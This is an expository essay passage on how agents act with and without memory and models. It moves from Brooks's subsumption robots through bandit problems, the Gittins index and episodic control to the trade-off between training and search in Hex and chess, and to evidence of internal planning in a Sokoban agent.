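In the mid-1980s, most robot designers expected a robot to build a model of its surroundings from sensor data, use the model to make a plan, and then carry it out. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a family of robots that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built without a central model or a planner.

Their programs used what he called the subsumption architecture, a stack of layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce some behavior. Each layer is a network of small finite-state machines with timers. Engineers add a new layer by connecting it to the wires of the layers below, and leave those layers otherwise unchanged. When a higher layer suppresses a lower one, its message replaces the lower layer's message on a wire for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to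 stay in control.

The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a repelling force that weakened with distance, so Allen would sit in the middle of a room and scurry away when someone approached. The second layer sent Allen in a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third steered it toward distant places. A reflex in the lowest layer still stopped the robot whenever something was directly in front of it.

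Tom and Jerry were two toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them. They needed so little computing that the whole program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Genghis, a one-kilogram, six-legged robot, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat without keeping a central record of where its legs were.

The most ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behavior modules sent no messages to one another and instead responded to what its sensors detected, an approach Brooks summed up as "the world is its own best model". One module positioned the robot in front of a can. The arm began to move when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, so Herbert didn't need a memory bit to record whether it was time to drive or reach. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between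 its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

Some of the robots did more than Omohundro's definition of a stimulus-response system allows. Squirt hid in dark corners and moved toward a noise only after a few minutes of silence, so it had to keep track of time. Toto built a map in which a separate piece of the control network represented each landmark and linked to the pieces for neighboring landmarks. The robots show how much is possible without a central model, but a system without a central model can still have memory.

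Brooks also made a more general argument from the history of life. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple to add once a creature can sense and move well. He acknowledged that the dates could also mean that symbols were the key invention and that progress was fast once they existed. He answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his, which was reasonable evidence about navigation but little evidence about language.

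### Tasks that the present scene cannot settle

Kirsh understood Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He agreed that a surprising amount of it doesn't. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a correct piece never blocks another correct piece, so a player who looks closely enough never needs to think ahead. This kind of direct control works when the present scene contains enough information to choose an action that won't cause irreversible harm later.

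He listed five kinds of activity that often fail this test:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- following a recipe or advice, which requires seeing the situation from an outside point of view
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a package needs
- creative activity, including much of conversation

Making tea for guests combines several of these. Pouring and stirring can be direct responses, but the number of cups depends on guests who may be in another room, and how best to arrange the tray depends on what still has to go on it and on the route to the parlor.

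Later experience with robots partly supported Kirsh. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, found no record that Herbert had ever retrieved a can flawlessly, and reported that no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat quotes another roboticist, Hartley, who found that very similar states of the world "could mean different things depending on the context", much as the two junctions do. Gat's own example is a robot that hits a wall because the sonar pulse bounces away from its sensor. The robot could have stopped if it had remembered detecting the wall a moment earlier.

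Herbert's failures are weaker evidence against small programs. Tooth, a robot with two microcontrollers, each with about 2,000 bytes of memory, collected foam cups and returned them to a light in dozens of trials without failing. But its task was simpler than Herbert's, and its engineers had to rewrite the program to change its task. According to Gat, the usual solution by the late 1990s was to combine three components: direct control with little or no memory, a sequencer that uses information about the past, and a planner that makes predictions about the future.

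*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's work, reproduces later remarks in which he said critics were wrong to think he had rejected every kind of representation. He objected to AI's traditional representation schemes and to explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed "partial models of the world". This leaves a narrower dispute about whether scattered partial models are enough for tasks like making tea. Kirsh accepted that linked finite-state machines could cope with simple futures, but argued that they would become unreliable when the future branches in many ways, and that choosing the right response to every failure would take a vast number of states. A large enough machine could in principle meet this objection.

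### A table with a row for every history

Any policy without random choices assigns one action to each history of sensations, so a table could list every possible history with its action. For any fixed number of steps, a machine that only looked up the current history in this table would behave exactly as the policy does, even if the policy came from years of learning and planning. In the maze, the table needs only two rows, one for turning left after seeing one junction and one for turning right after seeing two.

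As with the table for chess, the obstacle is the number of rows. In the grid world, which has nine sensations, a table for all histories of up to ten steps has 9 + 9² + … + 9^10 rows, or about 3.9 billion. At three bits a row, it would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A table for up to twenty steps would have about 1.4 × 10^19 rows and take up about five million terabytes.

The stimulus-response stage is therefore best understood as a limit on resources rather than a separate kind of behavior. A system that looks up its responses can act intelligently, but it often can't if it stores only a few responses and no record of the past. Many designs fall between the nine-entry table and the full table of histories, including neural networks that choose good chess moves without searching ahead.

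Gat discusses a related idea, the universal plan, which stores an action for every state a robot could be in. He objects that a robot often can't tell which state it is in, and that the plan ignores what has happened so far. A table that stores an action for every history avoids both problems, but it needs far more rows.

Filling in a large table may also require the kind of reasoning that the agent using it avoids. Kirsh considers a table that gives the right grip for every object, given its shape, hardness, smoothness and weight. He concludes that the table would be enormously complex and that designers would need a general analysis of grasping to construct it. Natural selection can fill in a small table by trial and error. Viruses, Omohundro's natural example of this stage, presumably acquired their responses this way.

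## Learning and memory

A fixed table of responses can hold only what the shaper knew, or what selection had already favored, before the agent began to act. When something important differs from one life to the next, no fixed table suits every case, and an agent may do better by learning for itself. Omohundro's example is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot-machine levers whose payoffs follow unknown distributions. The problem is simple to state, but *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

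### Two pulls

A version with two pulls is small enough to solve by hand. A safe lever gives an average reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the shaper considers every chance of a win between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The first pull of the unknown lever earns 0.5 on average, just like the safe one, but its result is useful. Under this uniform prior, the estimated chance of a win is the number of wins plus one, divided by the number of pulls plus two, as if the agent had started with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. After a real win the estimate rises to 2/3, and after a loss it falls to 1/3. The agent should therefore repeat the unknown lever after a win and take the safe one after a loss, which earns

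$$0.5+\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times0.5=1.083.$$

Pulling the safe lever twice earns 1.0. Pulling the safe lever first and the unknown one second also earns 1.0, because the agent gets the information too late to use it.

| Safe lever's average payoff | Unknown lever first | Safe lever twice | Gain from trying the unknown lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.083 | 1.000 | 0.083 |
| 0.55 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 0.008 |
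| 0.60 | 1.133 | 1.200 | −0.067 |

In the middle row, the agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull for information that adds 0.058 to the second. A learner also needs some way to register the result and act on it. If that costs the shaper as little as 0.01 per life, the better design at 0.55 is one that always pulls the safe lever. At 0.50, learning would survive a cost of 0.01 but not one of 0.1. (For animals, the costs include energy and early mistakes.)

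A shaper that knew the lever's chance of winning would not need a learner. It could build an agent that always pulled the better lever for that world, and this agent would average 1.25 over two pulls. If the shaper doesn't know the chance and the agent doesn't learn, the average is 1.0. The learner makes up a third of the difference. Learning also helps only if the agent can find out what the shaper didn't know. If the chance of winning changed at random before every pull, a win would give no information about the next pull, and the unknown lever would be worth 0.5 however many times the agent had tried it.

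A longer life makes learning more attractive. With one pull, the unknown lever is worth trying only if the safe lever pays less than 0.5. This break-even point rises to 0.556 with two pulls, 0.591 with three, and 0.616 with four. If the safe lever pays 0.6, an agent with four pulls earns an average of 2.433 by trying the unknown lever first, compared with 2.400 by always pulling the safe one.

The two-pull learner also shows that the boundary between Omohundro's stages is loose. If the agent senses each payoff, its policy is "after a win, pull the unknown lever again; after a loss, take the safe one". The second action depends only on the current sensation, so a stimulus-response system could do the same. Memory matters once the same sensation calls for different actions, as at the two identical junctions. For example, a loss is a good reason to leave a lever on the first pull but not after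 nine wins.

### The Gittins index

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of unknown levers and pulls. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that under certain conditions an agent can rate each lever separately and always pull the one with the highest rating. This rating is now called the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

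For a lever, the certain option is a fixed payment per pull. The index is the payment at which the agent would be indifferent between taking it forever and pulling the lever at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment whenever it likes. The break-even points above are the same idea for a fixed number of pulls. If the agent has no last pull but discounts later payoffs by a factor γ at each step, the index is

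$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{\tau-1}r_{\tau-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{\tau-1}\right]}.$$

Here r_0, r_1 and so on are the lever's payoffs, and τ is the number of pulls before the agent stops, which can depend on the results so far. The symbol "sup" means the highest value that any stopping rule can reach or approach. With γ = 0.75 and an untried lever, stopping at the first loss gives 1.131/1.848 = 0.612. The best rule, which sometimes continues after a loss that follows a run of wins, gives 0.621. The lever's average payoff is only 0.5, and the rest of the index comes from being able to continue if the lever turns out to be good and leave if it doesn't.

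Scully and Terenin illustrate the benefit of this rating with boxes instead of levers. An agent has already opened a box containing a prize of 10. It may open two more, at a cost of 1 each, and will keep only the best prize. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing with equal probability, while box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one, it should choose box 1, which gives 11 on average after costs, against 10.6 for box 2. But because it can open the other box if the first is empty, it should start with box 2, which gives 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with box 1.

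The agent can use the index to choose correctly without comparing whole plans. A box's index is the sure prize g at which opening it just breaks even. For box 1, ½ × (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12, and for box 2, ⅕ × (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13, so the agent should open box 2 first.

For levers with discounting, the guarantee that the highest index is always the best choice depends on several conditions:

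- The levers are independent, so results from one give no information about another.
- The agent pulls one lever at a time, and the others stay exactly as they were.
- The agent has a correct prior and wants the highest expected total.
- The discount factor is constant and payoffs are bounded.

*General Gittins index processes in discrete time* (El Karoui and Karatzas, 1993) gives a proof that covers levers whose future payoffs depend on their whole past, not just their current state. The other conditions are harder to relax. With a fixed number of pulls, for example, every pull shortens the time left for all the levers, so the unused ones don't really stay as they were. Jacko notes that the index rule is then only approximate, but approaches the optimum as the number of pulls grows.

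### Leaving a lever and coming back

Omohundro (2012) describes the optimal strategy as exploring first, by trying both levers, and then exploiting, by pulling only the better one. He says the Gittins indices show when to switch. But the index policy often has no single switching point.

*Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces some of Gittins's own values for a discount factor of 0.75. The entry presents its counts as actual wins and losses, but the numbers make sense only if each count includes the imaginary win or loss from the uniform prior. After subtracting those, the values are:

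| Record of the lever | Estimated chance of a win | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.67 | 0.7465 |
| Untried | 0.50 | 0.6211 |
| One win, one loss | 0.50 | 0.5760 |
| One win, two losses | 0.40 | 0.4641 |
| One loss | 0.33 | 0.4256 |

Suppose an agent with two untried levers, A and B, starts with A and wins. A's index rises to 0.7465, so the agent stays. Then A loses, its index falls to 0.5760, and the agent moves to B, whose index is 0.6211. The agent now estimates a 0.5 chance of winning on either lever, but it knows less about B and so has more to gain from trying it. If B loses, its index falls to 0.4256 and the agent goes back to A. The agent has left a lever and returned to it within four pulls, without separate phases for exploring and exploiting.

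Omohundro's picture is more accurate in the long run. Jacko reports that Frank Kelly divided the optimal strategy for discounted payoffs into three stages. The agent first gathers information by favoring whichever lever has failed less often, then gradually departs from that rule, and finally pulls the same lever every time.

That final lever may be the worse one. Suppose an agent with the same discount factor has one untried lever and a safe lever that pays 0.5. If it tries the unknown lever and loses, that lever's index falls to 0.4256. The optimal policy is then to take the safe lever forever, although there is still a one in four chance that the unknown lever is better. The agent will never find out, because it learns only from the levers it pulls. Even a rational agent with unlimited computing can therefore settle permanently on the worse lever.

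### What the agent has to remember

A learner on a two-lever bandit needs little memory. If every pull wins or loses and the chances don't change, the order of past results doesn't matter, so the learner only has to store four counts, the wins and losses on each lever. For 100 pulls, four seven-bit counters take 28 bits in total, while a list of every result would take 100 bits. For 10,000 pulls, the counters take 56 bits and the list takes 10,000.

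Working out the best action for every possible set of counts is much harder. Jacko's software solves the problem for up to 1,440 pulls on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. A shaper might do this once and install the answers, but a large table of them would need far more memory than the counters. Some good rules need almost no computation. Kelly proved that as the discount factor approaches 1, and under a technical condition on the prior, the Gittins policy reduces to pulling the lever with fewer losses and breaking ties in favor of the one with more wins.

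One way to judge such rules is by their regret, the difference between what an agent earns and what it would have earned by always pulling the better lever. With two levers and uniform priors, the better lever wins two thirds of the time on average, so an agent that knew which lever was better would win about 2,000 times in 3,000 pulls. Jacko calculates that the best possible learner would win only about five fewer. An agent that chose levers by flipping a coin would win 500 fewer.

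Learners can't avoid regret altogether. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit for any rule that does reasonably well on every pair of levers. If the worse lever wins with probability p and the better one with probability q, the regret after T pulls eventually grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{q-p}{D(p,q)}\,\ln T,\qquad D(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

D measures how easily results can distinguish a lever with probability p from one with probability q. For levers that win 50% and 70% of the time, D is about 0.087. In the long run, each tenfold increase in total pulls adds at least 5.3 to the regret, or about 26 more pulls of the worse lever. An agent that wants to do well over an unlimited future has to keep checking the lever it believes to be worse, but less and less often.

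A popular way to do this is to choose the lever with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its observed success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries a lever and grows slowly while the agent neglects it, so the agent eventually tries neglected levers again. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) credits Fu Chang and Lai with first recognizing that Gittins indices behave similarly in the limit.

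The obvious alternative, pulling whichever lever has the better record so far, does badly. Jacko calculated its performance exactly for four pairs of levers with success rates from 10% to 90%, over runs of 120 to 2,400 pulls. Nearly every other learning rule did better, because this rule too often settles on the worse lever after early bad luck. Simple learning therefore needs a rule for exploring as well as memory, but neither has to be large.

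### Remembering particular events

Counts are enough when all pulls are alike. In a more varied world, an agent that takes a long series of actions and then receives a large reward may not know which actions mattered. Episodic memory lets it store the whole series and repeat it. Psychologists associate this kind of memory with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain.

Lengyel and Dayan argue in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* that a limited agent may have reason to rely on a single memory instead of combining all its experience into a model of the world. They say a model is useful only if the agent can also search it, and a limited agent searches it inaccurately.

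They tested this with small decision trees. In a typical tree, the agent makes two choices in a row, each from four actions. Each choice leads by chance to one of three new situations, and the last situation gives a reward. At first, the agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards.

A planner estimates them all from experience and calculates the best action. Lengyel and Dayan add random errors to the values it calculates to represent limited working memory. The episodic agent does no such calculation. Whenever a reward is larger than it expected, it stores the sequence of situations and actions that led to the reward. If it returns to one of those situations, it repeats what it did, and if it has several stored sequences for that situation, it follows the one with the highest reward.

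With little experience, the episodic agent earned more than the error-prone planner. Early on, the planner's estimates for different actions are close together, so even small errors can change which action looks best. The episodic agent's advantage lasted longer when each action could lead to four new situations than when it could lead to two. But the episodic agent soon stopped improving, because it kept relying on single lucky outcomes, and the planner overtook it.

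Lengyel and Dayan don't simulate habits, which they define as stored values for actions. The agent adjusts these values a little after each experience and looks them up when it has to act. For the comparison with habit, Lengyel and Dayan rely on an earlier analysis by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan, which found that habits outperform planning after long experience but develop slowly, because the agent revises each estimate using others that may also be wrong. Lengyel and Dayan conclude that an agent should depend on episodes first, then on planning, and finally on habit, and that in some environments the period for planning may be quite short.

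They also chose the size of the planner's errors by hand, and larger errors keep the episodic agent ahead for longer. Their trees never return to an earlier situation, a restriction they describe as much too severe. The analysis shows that episodic control can be the best choice, but not how often it is.

### Episodic control in video games

Nine years later, researchers at Google DeepMind tried the idea on a larger scale. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave an agent a table that records, for each situation s and action a, the highest total reward R that it has ever received after taking a in s. After each game, the agent updates every entry it used:

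$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\{Q(s,a),R\}.$$

In a familiar situation, the agent usually picks the action with the highest stored value. In a new one, it averages the values stored for the most similar situations it remembers (11 in the Atari games). It compresses each screen to 64 numbers and stores up to a million values for each action, discarding the least recently used.

On five Atari games, this agent learned faster at first than three leading neural-network systems, which learn by adjusting their connections slightly after each batch of experience. It was faster partly because situations in the games recur. About 60% of the situations in Q\*bert and 10% of those in Frostbite exactly matched one already in the table. Some of the networks eventually overtook the agent on Q\*bert and River Raid.

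Three-dimensional mazes were a harder test because fewer than one situation in a thousand recurred exactly. In a maze where the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons, the episodic agent needed fewer than 3 million frames, or about 14 hours of play, to reach a level that took the competing network more than 40 million steps. In another maze, where rewards were rare, the episodic agent's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while the network's never did. In the simplest maze, which contained only apples, the network caught up and finished with a more efficient strategy.

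These results agree with Lengyel and Dayan's prediction about early learning, and the maze results suggest that episodic control doesn't require exact repetition. However, actions in both sets of games had predictable effects. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule is unsuitable where chance matters, because it can never lower an entry.

In the bandit, an unknown lever that has paid 1 even once keeps a score of 1 forever under this rule. An agent using the rule would usually prefer that lever to a safe one paying 0.6, even if the unknown lever paid 1 only one time in ten. An agent that kept the four counts would soon detect the mistake.

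### Does episodic memory need its own stage?

Omohundro originally included episodic memory in deliberation but later put it between simple learning and deliberation. Lengyel and Dayan's work gives some support to the later position. In their simulations, a planner that made no errors did better than the episodic agent at every level of experience. The episodic agent was useful only because real planners have limited computing power, so we should expect planning to replace episodic memory as computing power increases.

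Its position relative to simple learning is less clear. The DeepMind agent's millions of entries take far more memory than a few counts or habits, so the method comes later in an ordering by memory. But in Lengyel and Dayan's account, a single agent relies on episodes before it has formed any habits, which puts the method earlier in an ordering by experience. Omohundro's graph leaves out experience, yet two agents with identical computers might reasonably use different methods because one is newer to its environment.

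The mechanisms also overlap. In the mazes, the DeepMind agent averaged 50 remembered situations, so its estimate was already something like a statistic. Lengyel and Dayan similarly argue that recalling every similar episode and weighting each by its similarity would turn episodic memory into general knowledge. They doubt that people can do this, because it is hard to recall many closely related events separately.

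Later designs tend to combine the methods. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) treats a table of episodes and a slowly trained network as complementary, since the table learns quickly but generalizes poorly. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) criticizes earlier episodic agents for having no way to choose between the predictions of a fast learner and a slow one, and proposes an agent with both learners.

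Episodic memory also has uses that don't fit between the two neighboring stages. However well a scrub jay can plan, it does better to remember exactly where it hid food than to search wherever food is likely to be. A planner can also use stored events to build or correct its model, the role Omohundro first gave them. It therefore seems better to treat episodic memory as a mechanism that agents can use at several stages.

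## Deliberation with a model of the world

Deliberation requires a model, a description of how the world changes in response to each action. An agent with a model can compare actions it has never tried. A driver who knows only the average time for each road can tell which has been faster, but the averages are little help on an evening when conditions are new. Omohundro puts deliberation after simple learning because an agent needs memory to hold a model and time to use it.

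### One planning cycle

Suppose the driver is about to leave work on the night of a ball game. As before, 101 takes 35 minutes when clear and 65 when jammed, and 280 takes 45. The driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the crowd will jam the second half of 101. The first half takes 15 minutes in any case. At the midpoint a cross street leads to 280, and going home that way takes another 28 minutes. A planning cycle then has five steps.

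1. Predict. On 280, the driver gets home in 45 minutes. On 101, the driver reaches the midpoint after 15 minutes and sees either a clear road or a jam.
2. Search ahead. At the midpoint, staying on 101 takes another 20 minutes if it is clear or 50 if it is jammed, while crossing over takes 28.
3. Evaluate. If the road is clear, staying gives a total of 35 minutes. If it is jammed, crossing over gives 43. The average is 39, which beats 45.
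4. Act. The driver takes 101 as far as the midpoint, looks at the road, and plans again.
5. Correct the model. If crossing over takes 34 minutes instead of 28, the driver raises that estimate.

A driver who didn't consider the later decision would compare 280's time with 101's plain average of 50 minutes and take the slower road.

The correction shows why a model can be worth having. A simple learner would record the evening as one more trip on 101. The planner changes the estimate for the cross street, which improves its plans for every trip that uses the street, including trips to places it has never visited. Tonight's plan would still be right after the correction, since 280 becomes the better first choice only if crossing over takes more than 40 minutes.

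### The cost of looking ahead

The driver's problem has only a few possible endings, but every further step multiplies the number, as it does in the full formula for rational action. With b actions at each step and one result for each action, a search d steps deep has b^d endings.

A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves per turn on average, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The table counts each player's move separately and assumes a computer that checks a billion positions a second.

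| Moves ahead | Positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | about a microsecond |
| 4 | 810,000 | about a millisecond |
| 6 | 729 million | 0.7 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 7 days |

A computer 30 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time. Looking further ahead also requires more predictions to be right. If a model is right about each step 95% of the time, independently, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Chess programs avoid this problem because they know the rules exactly, but a robot or a driver has to work from an approximate model.

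Search programs reduce their work mainly by stopping before the end of the game to estimate how good the position is, and by skipping moves that can't affect the decision. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already found, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to that move. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, and Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses it. If the program always examines the best moves first, a search eight moves deep evaluates only 1.6 million final positions instead of 656 billion and still gives the same answer.

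Monte Carlo tree search divides a fixed amount of computation unevenly among the moves. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, uses a version guided by a neural network. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the network estimates a position's value and gives a probability for each move. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates this position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of each move that led there.

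The most promising move is the one with the highest score, which in a simple form is

$$Q+c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

Q is the average result of the move so far, p is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Like the upper confidence bound for bandits, the score gives neglected moves a bonus. Here is an invented example after ten simulations, with c = 1:

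| Move | p | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The next simulation tries B. If the result is 0, B's average falls to 0.45 and its score to 0.65, so the program goes back to A. It rarely tries C unless A and B start to look bad. The program can stop after any number of simulations and play the move it has tried most. Deciding when to stop is a problem for meta-reasoning.

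### A hundred possible environments

Omohundro's example for the deliberative stage is an agent that could find itself in any of several complex environments and lacks the memory to store the best responses for all of them. He gives no figures, so suppose there are 100 environments, and that for each one the shaper can install either a 1 MB table of responses or a 10 KB model from which the agent can compute the table.

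Storing every table takes 100 MB, while storing every model takes only 1 MB. Once the agent has discovered which environment it is in, it needs another 1 MB for the table it computes, for a total of about 2 MB. Omohundro's agent deletes the models it doesn't need before expanding the right one into a table, which reduces the total to about 1 MB.

Saving memory this way requires more computing time. If the table has a million entries and each takes a millisecond to compute, the agent needs about 17 minutes. Computing all 100 tables would take 28 hours, but the agent computes only the one for the environment it is in. Adding possible environments therefore increases the memory needed but not the computing time. With 10,000 possible environments, the tables would take 10 GB and the models with one expanded table about 101 MB, but computing that table would still take 17 minutes.

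This asymmetry applies to the agent but not to a shaper that fills in the tables. The shaper would need 28 hours to compute all 100 tables, but it would do so only once and could then copy them into a million agents. With that many copies, storing every table may be worth the memory.

The saving also depends on the environment. An agent that has to act well in its first few minutes can't wait for the computation. If the environment changes every hour, the agent has to keep all its models and will spend more than a quarter of its time computing tables. It may then do better to work out each response only when it needs one. An agent that meets 5,000 of the million situations would spend five seconds in total. Chess engines work this way, computing a move for the position on the board and ignoring most of the others.

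The tables must also have enough regularity for a short model to generate them. There are about 2^80,000 possible models of 10 KB, but 2^8,000,000 possible tables of 1 MB, so hardly any table has a model that short. Deliberation saves memory in chess because a few pages of rules determine the best move in every position. It would save no memory in a world where the right responses followed no pattern.

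Omohundro's agent deliberates once, to compute its table, and can then act by looking up responses, much like a stimulus-response system. This suggests that there may be a tradeoff between computing answers through deliberation and storing them, and experiments with board games have measured this tradeoff.

### Training against search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, using a tree of 64 positions for each search. He then had some of them play on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

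More training and more search each made the programs stronger, and each could replace the other. A program trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much computing during the game. This held until the program's search was down to a single position.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised by how easily one could substitute for the other. He suggested that search has to improve the answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all the positions that might occur. The example of the hundred environments involves the same difference.

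Whether more training or more search takes less computation overall depends on how often the program plays. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per position for search with one of Jones's networks. A tree of 512 positions therefore takes about 2.1 billion operations per move, and cutting this to one fifteenth saves about 2 billion. If the original training took 10^15 operations, ten times as much training adds another 9 × 10^15. The savings would equal the extra training after about 4.6 million moves, or over 100,000 games. The estimate is rough because Jones's ratio between training and search comes from networks of different sizes, but it shows why a program that will play only a few games should search more instead of training more.

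*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that later experiments by Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago. Those experiments concern the benefits of training, so they don't show that training and search trade off at the same rate in other games. Hex on a 9 × 9 board is also small enough for programs to play perfectly, unlike chess.

### Chess without search

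Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a program could play chess using stored answers. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. A single copy of Stockfish would take 8,864 days to compute the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program evaluates each legal move with the network and picks the one with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

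Ruoss and colleagues' chess network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

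Programs with and without search played each other in a tournament. In the Elo system, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16 | not tested | 2935 |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, used 400 simulations per move. That is fewer than the roughly 900 positions that can arise after one move by each player, but the search raised both programs' ratings by more than 400 points. Leela without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with it. As in Hex, a better network could replace a lot of search, although the two programs differ in many ways.

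The network without search sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves shared the highest value, it could switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them, and it occasionally drew or even lost. Each move was good by itself, but no plan connected them. Ruoss and colleagues reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

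Later networks are stronger and need less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself using search. With a single evaluation of the current position, the network was rated 2374 and needed about 7.6 billion operations per move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, whose rating was fixed at 2299 to set the scale, needs 427 billion. When the new network evaluated the position that each legal move would produce, its rating rose to 2466.

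These improvements haven't made search unnecessary. Monroe and colleagues also put their network into the full Leela engine, and the engine's rating with search was more than 100 points higher than with an older network of similar size. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but these come from a different list and aren't comparable with the figures above.

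The networks without search also depend on earlier search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's calculations, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on Leela's. Each network therefore stores an approximation of the results of planning done before the game.

Something resembling search may still happen inside these networks as they play. A network processes a position in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. Among smaller versions of Ruoss and colleagues' network, one with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles and one with two layers solved 55%, though both had equally many adjustable numbers. (More layers didn't always help, since a version with four solved only 41%.) *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites evidence from Jenner and colleagues that one of Leela's networks represents good future moves internally while choosing the current one. It also cites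 a finding by Sandmann and colleagues that such a network often computes a winning move in its middle layers and then replaces it with a safer one in the last layer.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Better evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to solve puzzles on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps and performed three rounds of internal computation before each action.

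Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for signs of future actions in the agent's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the agent would step on a given square again, and from which direction. Another classifier did the same for the direction of the next box push. Both were far more accurate than similar classifiers given only the board, so the agent's activity carried information about its future actions that such simple classifiers couldn't extract from the board.

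Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes, several of which grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. With four actions per step, a 20-step search covers about 1.1 trillion action sequences, while two 10-step searches that meet in the middle cover about 2.1 million in total. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the routes became more accurate.

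They then built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same goal, and directly altered the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. This is strong evidence that the planned routes influence the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it drops a blocked or inefficient route for a better one.

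Sokoban may also be an unusually favorable case, because its rules are predictable and the agent's network has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

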